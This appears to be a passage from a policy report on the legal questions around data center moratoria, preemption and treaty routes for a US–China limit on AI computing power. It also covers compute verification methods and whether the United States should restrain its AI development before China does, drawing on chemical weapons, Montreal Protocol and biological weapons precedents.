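*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such claims harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost of new barns fell on farmers elsewhere. The farmers conceded that the law treated California producers the same way. The Supreme Court ruled against them, and several justices doubted that judges could weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty.

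New York's pause would probably survive this kind of challenge, because it treats in-state and out-of-state companies the same. WilmerHale thinks a developer could still argue that several states' restrictions together hold back national infrastructure, but expects the evidence to be hard to assemble. Pauses in five or six large states would strengthen that argument, but a court would still judge one state's law at a time, and that state could point out that the others were free to build.

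A state would have a much weaker legal case if it admitted only data centers that served its own residents. A state can turn away data centers, but it probably can't forbid its power plants to supply one in another state. In 1982 the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from reserving cheap hydroelectric power for customers within the state.

Congress could end the uncertainty by permitting state laws that the dormant commerce clause would otherwise forbid. The Affordability and Jobs Act lets states charge data centers more than the federal minimum, which should protect those charges from most claims under that clause.

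### Moratoriums and the taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a rule that makes land nearly worthless can count as a taking. Whether a temporary moratorium counts depends on the circumstances. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners who could not build for 32 months argued that the agency automatically owed them money because they had lost all use of their property for that time. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying courts must consider the length of a halt along with the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

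The Court added that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve special skepticism. That may be one reason so many moratoria last 12 months. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) reports that courts often treat about a year as reasonable and examine open-ended moratoria more closely.

A company's claim also depends on how far its project has progressed. A company that has bought the land, obtained its permits and poured foundations has a much better claim than one with only an option to buy farmland, which has lost little that it owned. The company that has started building may also have "vested rights" under state law, which protect an approved project from later changes in the rules. Developers spend heavily on land, engineering and utility agreements before construction starts, and states disagree about whether that spending is enough to establish these rights.

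A company that wins a takings claim usually gets money, and the halt can stay in place. Halting dozens of half-built sites nationwide might lead to claims for tens of billions of dollars, since Stargate Abilene alone cost an estimated $32 billion. Congress could afford to pay if it considered the danger serious enough, but a rural county facing one large claim may have to give in before a judge rules.

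### The suit against Hill County

In May 2026, Hill County, south of Dallas, adopted the first countywide data center moratorium in Texas. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a one-year halt in areas outside city limits. On May 27, the developer RCM Hill sued in federal court for $100 million. The company had rights to buy about 800 acres near Hillsboro for a 1,235 MW campus (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*).

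K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) describes RCM Hill's claims that the moratorium had taken its property, denied it due process and interfered with its contracts. The company's simplest argument was that, under state law, a Texas county has only the powers the state gives it, and that no statute lets a county stop development. If that was right, the court did not need to decide the constitutional questions.

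The commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium on June 4, eight days after RCM Hill sued. They replaced it with a review process that requires large industrial projects to disclose their effects on roads, infrastructure and resources. K&L Gates notes that the county may lack authority for the review process too. In July RCM Hill dropped the suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 of the company's legal fees, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*.

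No court ruled on any of the claims, so the case set no precedent, but it shows how easily a developer can defeat a county whose powers are in doubt. County Judge Shane Brassell, who leads the commissioners, said the suit had at least revealed several projects that the county had not known about. The state could issue a pause that the county could not, and Governor Abbott issued one two months after the repeal.

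### Other suits against local pauses

Developers elsewhere have tried different arguments:

| Place | Developer's main argument |
|---|---|
| Chatham County, North Carolina | It spent more than $11 million on a 750 MW project after the county confirmed that zoning allowed it |
| Imperial County, California | State law requires an immediate threat for an emergency halt, and public opposition is not one |
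| Eagan, Minnesota | A city limit of 20 MW regulates electricity demand, which is the state utility commission's job |
| Nashville, Tennessee | The city singled out one company, denying it due process and equal protection |

The Chatham and Imperial cases come from Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*, the Eagan case from CBS News' *Lawsuit filed against Eagan asks court to void city's data center moratorium*, and the Nashville case from Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are 'Unconstitutional,' Lawsuits Claim* (2026).

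The arguments from state law look strongest. In July, a judge in the Imperial County case pressed the county to identify the harm that justified its freeze. Equal protection claims usually fail if the government had any rational reason for treating data centers differently, and their power use alone is probably such a reason. In October, a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a moratorium, partly because the company described its property interest inconsistently, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer may file again.

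More lawsuits are likely, however the early ones turn out. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap News that the suits cost developers fairly little but are a real expense for local governments. A town that wants its pause to survive a lawsuit should check its powers under state law, set an end date, exempt projects already under way and use the time to write permanent rules.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

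Suppose Congress required a federal license for any AI data center of 50 MW or more, and one state banned data centers of 20 MW or more. The state's stricter rule would stand if the federal law set a floor, which states may exceed, but not if it set a ceiling.

| Proposed data center | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | May go ahead | May go ahead |
| 30 MW | State ban stops it | May go ahead without a license |
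| 80 MW with a license | State ban stops it | May go ahead |
| 80 MW without a license | Both laws stop it | Federal law stops it |

In either case, a state that welcomed data centers could not exempt an 80 MW site from the license. The difference matters only if a state wants stricter rules than the federal government's.

Congress might write the ceiling so that it bars state restrictions only on data centers that need a federal license. A state could then ban a 30 MW site but would have to accept an 80 MW one, and a developer could escape the ban by building a larger site. The law would have to say whether states may ban sites below 50 MW, which need no federal license.

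If Congress said nothing about state law, the courts would have to infer what it wanted. Federal law overrides a state law if Congress has taken over the whole subject, if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. A company can obey both a federal license requirement and a state ban by not building, so the dispute would be about whether Congress had taken over the subject or whether the ban obstructed the federal law's purpose.

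The best precedent is a 1983 Supreme Court decision on nuclear power. In 1976 California had halted new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law encouraged nuclear power and gave the federal government control of its safety, but the Court upheld the California law. The state had argued that plants with nowhere to send their waste might become an economic burden, and the Court accepted that states could still judge whether a plant made economic sense. The Court indicated that a halt based on radiation safety would have been invalid.

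By the same reasoning, a state's 20 MW ban would probably survive a federal AI safety license if its purpose was to protect the state's water supply or electricity customers. A ban meant to prevent dangerous AI would be more vulnerable, because the license would cover the same danger. Governors who want a ban to last would therefore have a legal reason to justify it on water and electricity grounds, even if they were more worried about AI.

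Companies might accept a license in exchange for a ceiling, since one federal approval would replace the risk of refusal in every state. People who fear advanced AI might be tempted too, because they would gain a national rule. But a president who favored building could approve every application, and under a ceiling no state could refuse a project with a federal license. Congress could reduce that risk by making the ceiling apply only while the licensing agency tested models and inspected sites, and by letting state bans take effect again if it stopped.

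## What an agreement would require of American law

Congress could license or halt data centers without consulting any other country. If the United States promised China a limit on computing power, the promise would bind the United States, but American companies would probably have no duty to obey the limit until Congress passed a statute. The statute would have to make companies declare their chips and let inspectors check them. No federal law does this for AI today, and the reports that pending bills would require from data centers mostly cover electricity and water.

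### Treaty, joint approval or the president alone

The Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 if all of them vote. But *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for Congress (Mulligan 2023), cites estimates that more than 90 percent of American international agreements are executive agreements, which do not go to the Senate as treaties. Congress approves some of these by ordinary legislation, as it did the North American Free Trade Agreement. The president makes others alone, under powers the Constitution gives the office.

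The table assumes that all 56 Democrats in the new Senate vote in favor.

| Route | Who must approve | Republican senators needed | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate, then the president | 11 | Presidents have withdrawn alone, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether they may |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities of both houses and the president | 4, to end debate | Depends on the law that approved it |
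| Agreement by the president alone | The president | None | The president |

A treaty on computing power would also need support from the House, which does not vote on treaties but would have to pass the statute that carries this one out. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House could not refuse to fund a treaty the Senate had approved. James Madison, then a member of the House, disagreed, and no court has settled the question. An agreement approved by both houses avoids this problem because Congress can approve it and write the rules for companies in the same bill.

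Courts have not decided which subjects require a treaty. Some scholars think arms control requires one but trade does not, and a limit on AI chips could count as either. Congress has used the easier route of a joint resolution even for weapons, when it approved a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles.

A president can also make a promise with no legal force. Trump and Xi's apparently unwritten understanding on human control of military decisions was probably such a promise. Under a law passed in December 2022, the State Department must send Congress the text of new international agreements every month and put oral ones in writing.

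### Why a promise is not enough

An international obligation of the United States may not bind American courts, as *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) showed. A treaty required Texas police to tell José Medellín, a Mexican citizen later sentenced to death, that he could contact his consulate, but they did not. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. The Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international obligation, but held that neither the ruling nor the memorandum was law that Texas courts had to follow, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

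Some treaties are "self-executing," meaning courts can enforce them without a new statute. Mulligan explains that a treaty probably cannot be self-executing if it requires something only Congress can do. Lower courts have counted spending public money and creating crimes among those things. An agreement on computing power would need public money to pay inspectors and criminal laws to punish companies that hid chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids any doubt by requiring each country to pass its own laws, including criminal ones, as the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) noted in *Bond v. United States*.

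If the United States ratified MIRI's draft treaty but Congress passed no law to implement it, Amazon could still let a customer train a model at New Carlisle with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the treaty's limit, without breaking American law. The United States would be in breach, and China could respond by suspending its own compliance, but China could not sue Amazon in an American court for breaking the treaty.

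Congress can also override a treaty by passing a later statute that conflicts with it. American courts then apply the statute, even though the United States remains bound by the treaty under international law.

### How far a treaty can override the states

In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can let Congress regulate matters that would otherwise belong to the states. Two lower courts had struck down federal laws protecting migratory birds. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a similar law to carry it out, which the Court upheld.

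The Court has since become more cautious. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of a woman who had had an affair with her husband, slightly burning the woman's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the Court ruled that the statute did not cover her conduct, because Congress had not clearly indicated that it should reach purely local crimes. Three justices would have held that the treaty power gave the federal government no authority to punish her, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*.

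The two cases matter mainly for small clusters, because Congress can probably regulate large commercial data centers under its power over interstate commerce. MIRI's draft would cover anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which could include a university laboratory that sells nothing. After *Bond*, a court might read a vague statute as leaving that laboratory to state regulation, so Congress should write the chip threshold into the law.

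Courts can also strike down state laws that get in the way of foreign policy when no treaty is involved. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business in Burma when they bid for state contracts. Congress had given the president flexible power over sanctions on Burma, and the state law interfered with that power.

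The Supreme Court went further in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), holding by five votes to four that a California law conflicted with the president's foreign policy, although Congress had passed no statute overriding it. The law required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, which would have helped Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a German foundation.

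*Garamendi* seems to give a president more power than *Medellín* does, but the Court relied there on the practice of settling claims against foreign governments, which presidents have followed since 1799 and Congress has long accepted. In *Medellín* the Court suggested that a president needs that kind of history, and presidents have no such history of limiting computing power.

If a federal statute implemented the agreement, a state could not bar Chinese inspectors from data centers that the agreement allowed them to inspect. Courts might also strike down a state law requiring operators to publish their chip counts, as they did California's disclosure law, if the two countries had promised to keep the counts confidential. New York's pause would probably survive, because a limit on computing power does not require anyone to build data centers.

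### How Congress opened chemical plants to inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because its inspectors visit private factories as well as military sites. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* then had to set out the details for companies. By comparison, MIRI's draft would give governments 120 days to find and register every significant cluster of AI chips.

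The 1998 act requires anyone who makes, processes, uses, imports or exports a chemical covered by the convention to keep records and submit the reports the government needs for its declarations to the international inspectorate, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Those reports are to contain only the minimum information necessary. A company that fails to keep or submit records can be fined up to $5,000 for each violation.

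When the inspectorate announces a routine visit, the government is supposed to notify the plant within six hours. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but Congress barred employees of the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency from going along, presumably so that companies would not fear being caught for other violations. Inspectors can examine anything on the premises that bears on compliance, except financial, pricing, personnel and research data, which they may see only if the convention requires it. The same exclusion would ruin an AI inspection, since the code and records of a training run are research data.

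An owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason," and the government then needs a warrant. The kind depends on the inspection:

- For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows that the convention is in force, the plant has to report and the inspectorate chose it properly.
- For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

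China might be unable to supply that evidence without exposing its intelligence sources. Neither warrant would suit continuous monitoring well, because each must state when the inspection starts and ends. Many chemical plants also can't be routinely inspected more than once a year, and the same limit on data centers would allow far too few inspections to enforce MIRI's training limit.

Congress could instead make consent to monitoring a condition of a license to run a large cluster. In 1998 it did the opposite, barring the government from requiring companies to give up constitutional rights in return for a contract or other benefit. Courts might also limit how much monitoring a license could require companies to accept.

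Anyone who obstructs an authorized inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day. A year of obstruction would cost at most about $9 million, which a company spending billions of dollars on data centers could easily afford. The offender could also face a year in prison, which is probably a better deterrent.

Congress gave companies strong protection for their secrets. The government must generally keep confidential business information out of public records, and an official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for five years. A company can also sue the United States if an inspector reveals its secrets, and the government must disprove the claim once the company presents a basic case. Foreign businesses that encourage a leak face sanctions for at least ten years. Compensation may be adequate for a stolen chemical formula, but it would help much less if another government had copied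 a powerful AI model and put it to military use.

### The exemptions Congress added

The 1998 act contains three exemptions that would be tempting to copy for AI:

- The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.
- No sample may leave the United States for analysis.
- Companies need not report, or admit routine inspectors for, mixtures with less than 10 percent of some listed chemicals or less than 80 percent of others.

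*Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticized the rule that keeps samples in the United States, because detailed analysis in a certified foreign laboratory may be crucial to establishing whether a country has cheated. An equivalent rule for AI would keep code and models in the United States, which might be acceptable if inspectors could analyze them there on computers that both sides trusted.

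The national security exemption would do more damage to an agreement. Almost any leading AI data center serves some military or intelligence purpose, or could, so a president would almost always have a reason to keep inspectors out. China could claim the same right. An AI statute would work better if it let the president protect particular rooms or files but required another way to check the chips in those rooms.

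### Checking the chips that companies declare

Verification starts with a list of chips and their locations. Inspectors visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could begin immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that inspections need no new technology, but they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Counting can show that chips are missing from a site, but not what the remaining chips are doing or whether the company has others elsewhere.

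The next step is to account for how much computing each customer does. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies can use, which multiplies the number of chips a customer uses by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the number of seconds they run. A customer that runs 1,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed for 30 days performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level at which MIRI's draft bans training.

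*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total computing use to BIS twice a year, backed by billing and usage records. These reports would reveal when a customer had used far more computing than it had admitted. The reports alone could not show whether the computing was used for training or for answering questions, and a customer could divide its work among several cloud companies unless they shared information. A 30-day training run could also end months before BIS learned of it.

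Inspectors therefore need a way to test the records. They could rerun a sample of the declared work in a small data center that both countries trust, then check whether the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices on the network cables that would record the data chips exchange, and sensors that would measure things such as power use. Inspectors could add both to existing data centers to help with verification, but neither is ready to withstand a government determined to cheat.

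A low limit on training leaves inspectors very little room for error. New Carlisle can perform about 10<sup>28</sup> operations a year at realistic speeds, so 1 percent of its capacity could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. To rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup>, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.01 percent of its capacity.

Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips instead. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but have only slow links to the rest of the building. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers but not the constant exchange of results that a large training run normally needs. At 40 percent of peak speed, a single group of 128 H100s would take about 60 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations but only seven and a half months to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so slow links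 would enforce a high limit much better than MIRI's low one. They would also be less effective against reinforcement learning, which is easier to divide among separate groups of chips.

### Checks built into the chips

A chip can help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. The chip signs each reply with a secret digital key. If someone extracts the key, another machine can impersonate the chip and give a false location.

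Chips could also keep a protected record of their work. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what a data center is doing, but the security problems are unsolved and owners might have to replace chips that lack the right features. American and Chinese inspectors would each have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies. A check on location alone would be easier to build, but it would miss a forbidden training run at a declared site.

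### Finding the chips that nobody declared

Large data centers are recognizable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They estimate that 10 MW can power about 10,000 H100 chips. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container.

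Electricity records have similar limits. A large load that stays steady day and night could come from a data center, a cryptocurrency mine, or a factory. A hidden cluster drawing 100 kilowatts would look like one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also usually need a utility's cooperation to see its records, whereas satellite imaging needs no permission from the country below.

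A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, which is near the limit of what satellites reliably detect, would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three days and 10<sup>26</sup> in less than ten months if it ran at 40 percent of peak speed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that cheats might use small secret data centers of this kind, because inspectors would very likely know about the large ones.

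Sales records help narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could then contain at most roughly a million chips, but if those chips were as fast as H100s, it could still have more computing power than New Carlisle. Investigators would also still need to find out where the traced chips are.

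Scher and Thiergart would rather track new chips from the factory than rely on finding secret buildings. Tracking works well for future production but does not locate chips that disappeared before the agreement began.

Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs, interviews with employees and ordinary intelligence work, which may reveal violations that satellites miss. None of these needs much new technology, and each could expose a hidden site or a false record at a declared one. They would be least reliable if only a few loyal people knew about the violation.

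### What American law would give the inspectors

| What inspectors need | What law or pending bills would supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of large sites | PJM's registry of customers that need 50 MW or more; the environmental reporting bill, for AI sites above 50 MW | Smaller sites |
| Number and type of chips | The Chip Security Act, for exported chips | A register of chips inside the United States |
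| Who used the chips and for how long | Nothing in force | Regular usage records from cloud companies and other owners |
| Notice of large training runs | Biden's 2023 order, until Trump revoked it | A lasting statute, probably with a lower threshold |
| Entry to private sites | The moratorium bill, for federal inspectors | Entry for foreign inspectors and continuous monitoring |
| Protection of secrets | The environmental reporting bill, for information given to the EPA | Rules on what foreign inspectors may see, with penalties for leaks |

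The environmental reports would show inspectors how much power and water a data center used, but nothing about its chips or training runs. Two data centers could report the same electricity and water use for a year even if one had been used to answer customers' questions and the other to train a forbidden model.

Power figures would become more useful once companies had to declare their chips. If a company declared 20,000 H100s, inspectors would expect the site to draw about 28 MW. A reported load of 100 MW would be a good reason to visit, though the company might have an innocent explanation, such as other computers in the same building.

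Congress could add chip counts to the reporting bill in a few lines, but the EPA may be the wrong agency to collect them. Its job under the bill is to publish information, while an agreement would probably require chip records to stay confidential. The Commerce Department would be a more natural choice because it already handles chip exports and chemical weapons declarations. The two agencies could compare power figures without combining their inspections, which would respect the separation Congress wanted in 1998.

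None of this would by itself give China a right to inspect. Congress would still have to authorize foreign inspectors and decide what they could see. But a domestic register would save time, because companies would already have counted their chips and an American agency would have checked at least some of the counts.

### Could state pauses count as compliance?

A state pause could help the United States comply with an agreement that limited construction, but it would not be enough on its own. If the United States and China agreed to stop building AI data centers of 50 MW or more for a year, New York would not fully comply because its order has exemptions, and states with no pause would not comply at all.

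The federal government would also be responsible if New York ended its pause early. Under *Murphy*, Congress could not order the state to keep the pause, but it could pass a national ban that applied wherever a state lacked an equally strict one. New York could then enforce its own rule, and the federal ban would take effect there if the state dropped that rule.

If the agreement capped the number of chips in each country, a state pause on data center construction might make the American cap easier to meet, but companies could still add chips to existing buildings or build in another state. A pause would not help meet a limit on training, because a data center already running in New York could exceed it.

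## Does acting first strengthen or weaken the United States in negotiation?

Congress could halt data center construction before China has promised anything. Some people think this would make an agreement more likely, because Chinese leaders would see that Washington was willing to hold back its own companies. Others think it would give away restraint that China might have made concessions to get. Which side is right depends mostly on how much China could gain by continuing to develop AI quickly while the United States held back.

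### The case for acting first

A government can show it is sincere by doing something expensive. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, recommends that a country hoping for a matching response choose steps that are costly and hard to reverse. A construction halt would cost American companies far more than a summit statement does.

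A halt might also ease Chinese suspicion. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *MAD problem*, says Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. Officials remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century and fear a deal that would lock China into second place. They would find it harder to accuse the United States of seeking only its own lead if it had already stopped adding chips.

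Acting first would also give the government practice. Officials who had registered chips and inspected data centers at home could offer China procedures that already worked. This is a better argument for a chip register or a license than for the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, whose quarterly reports would leave out chips.

Finally, a company that faces limits at home has a reason to want the same limits on its rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers who are already urging governments to impose restraint across the field. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing," the Center for American Progress reported. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have resisted the idea, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly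 relevant N-2 problem*. Nvidia would sell fewer chips under a worldwide limit, so it would probably not support one even after a halt at home.

### The case for waiting

In 2026, more than a thousand AI employees asked Washington to back an international effort to pace AI. The economist Christian Catalini then asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* listed this concern among the main objections. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* called the request "unilateral technological disarmament" and argued that a pact would slow only the United States because nobody could check China's compliance.

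If Congress stopped data center construction before a deal, American negotiators would also have less to trade. The United States has about seven times China's computing power, and a promise to stop adding more may be the most valuable thing it could offer. The president could still threaten to resume construction, but under the moratorium bill, resuming would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, so Beijing might not believe the threat.

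China could also benefit from delaying an agreement, because each month of a one-sided halt would shrink the American lead and China could expect better terms later. The Brussels Times argues that even a shared slowdown would come at a bad time for China, which is catching up in AI models and adding power plants much faster than the United States.

Dossier cites the Paris climate agreement as a warning. The United States did promise to cut its emissions while China could let its own rise until about 2030, but Dossier is wrong that China did "absolutely nothing." China added 430 GW of wind and solar capacity in 2025 alone.

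### When restraint is the best answer to restraint

Two tables show why people can disagree about acting first even if they agree that a shared limit would be best. Suppose each country chooses either to restrain its AI development or to race. If both restrain it, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A country that restrains its development alone gets 0. The numbers are invented, and at first only their ranking matters.

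In the first table, racing alone is worth 3. A country might value it this little if it feared losing control of its own AI.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **U.S. restrains** | U.S. 4, China 4 | U.S. 0, China 3 |
| **U.S. races** | U.S. 3, China 0 | U.S. 2, China 2 |

If China is sure the United States will restrain itself, China gets a payoff of 4 by doing the same and 3 by racing, so it restrains itself too. If China expects the United States to race, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races. Each country does best by matching the other, and an American halt that China can see and trust would lead to the best result for both.

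In the second table, racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **U.S. restrains** | U.S. 4, China 4 | U.S. 0, China 5 |
| **U.S. races** | U.S. 5, China 0 | U.S. 2, China 2 |

Now China does better by racing whatever the United States does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the United States holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the United States races. If the United States halted unconditionally, China would race and the United States would get 0. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and the first one an assurance game.

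Trust matters even in the first table. If neither country can see what the other is doing, restraint is the better choice for a country only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to show restraint too. At exactly two-thirds, both choices are worth about 2.7 on average. Wagman likewise writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

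An American president would not know which table described China. Compared with a mutual race worth 2, a permanent halt would be a good bet only if China was more likely than not to follow.

### Which table fits China?

China's present behavior does not settle the question, because in both tables the best response to a racing rival is to race. China would be building as fast as it could in either case.

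Some evidence supports the first table. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes Chinese leaders as open to the idea that sharing what they have learned may serve China's interests. Xi Jinping and the party journal *Qiushi* have both warned about losing control of AI. These warnings may not be sincere, but a government that believed them would see less value in racing alone. China also has less to gain from racing because it would struggle to build a large lead without American chips. Export controls may therefore bring China's situation closer to the first table, even as they make China more suspicious of American motives.

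Other evidence suggests that acting first weakens the United States. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that China narrowed the American lead during 2026 and focused on open-source models while AI employees in the West were asking for a slower pace. Xi did not agree to a slowdown at the September summit. The Brussels Times reported that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan for pacing AI a Cold War playbook.

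Chinese leaders also have to guess which table describes the United States. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins," as Common Dreams reported, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has said it is "game over" if America doesn't win. Leaders who take those remarks literally would conclude that the United States would never keep a promise to hold back. An actual American halt would be evidence against that conclusion.

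China might also prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, especially if restraint meant freezing each country's computing power at its present level. This case is worse than those in either table because no sequence of moves would produce an agreement. The United States would then have to offer a different limit or add something China wanted, such as chips for approved uses.

### How limits at home can strengthen a negotiator

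The tables treat each country as one player, but an American president also has to satisfy Congress. Putnam (1988), a political scientist, described diplomacy as two negotiations, one with foreign governments and one with people at home. He called all the agreements that a negotiator's own side would approve a "win-set". A deal is possible only if it falls within both countries' win-sets.

A small win-set can be an advantage. During talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the U.S. secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Panama could not get more by pressing President Carter for terms the Senate would reject. Meunier and her coauthors similarly argue that the European Union's institutions have strengthened its hand in trade talks with the United States.

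A president negotiating an AI treaty in 2027 could tell Xi that the treaty needed at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate, and that those senators would insist on inspections in China. If Congress had already passed an unconditional halt, Xi could reply that American politicians had accepted limits without any such inspections. The halt would have revealed that a wider range of agreements could win ratification than the president wanted to admit.

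But a small win-set also makes failure more likely. The two sides may find no deal that both can approve, or a president may sign one and then fail to get it through Congress. Putnam calls the second outcome "involuntary defection." One of his examples is the Kennedy Round of trade talks, where American negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule and Congress refused to approve the change. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to worry about this, since an agreement on computing power would need a statute as well as a president's signature. Passing most of that statute in advance would make an American promise more believable.

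Putnam also describes a case in which acting first worked after the parties had agreed on terms. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and Carter promised to let American oil prices rise. Germany and Japan kept their promises more than six months before Carter acted, so he could have backed out. He kept his promise anyway, because breaking it would have hurt him at home and abroad.

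### The aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A few other countries imposed full or partial bans, but most large European producers continued production. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that U.S. manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market because of the American ban and the fall in demand that preceded it.

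The fall in world production didn't last. According to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), a report for the U.S. Energy Department, the companies that reported their output made 812,522 metric tons of the two main CFCs in 1974, less than 600,000 in 1982 and 806,476 in 1987. Other countries and other uses, such as refrigeration, had replaced nearly all of the lost production.

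In September 1987, nine years after the ban, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Benedick (2005), who was the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that European governments, Japan and the Soviet Union had adamantly opposed controls. The treaty later led to the elimination of most ozone-depleting chemicals, and the ozone layer began to recover.

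The threat of further American rules did more to produce this result than the 1978 ban. By 1986, after scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, managers at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected strict domestic regulation. DuPont endorsed international limits that September. It also expected to profit from substitutes that would sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs, and it wanted assurance that the treaty would not give European competitors an advantage.

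AI companies have the same reason to want their rivals bound, but they have no safer substitute to sell at a higher price. Their support may also make a treaty look suspicious. European chemical makers, for example, feared that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. The Brussels Times notes that a slowdown that bound China would stop the race while American companies were still ahead.

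The aerosol ban also made later cuts harder for the United States. Other countries could meet their first targets by giving up aerosol sprays, but Americans had already done that. An early American halt would create the same disadvantage if an AI agreement set each country's limit as a share of the chips it had when the agreement was made. Congress could reduce this disadvantage by recording the number of chips in use in the year before a halt and having negotiators insist on that year as the baseline.

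### Nixon and biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and asked the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its stocks. Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban the weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972. Bidgood and Revill think Nixon's decision helped build momentum for the convention.

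The Soviet Union then cheated on a huge scale. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their weapons program at the end of 1971, just before the signing. The program eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence only in 1992, under American pressure.

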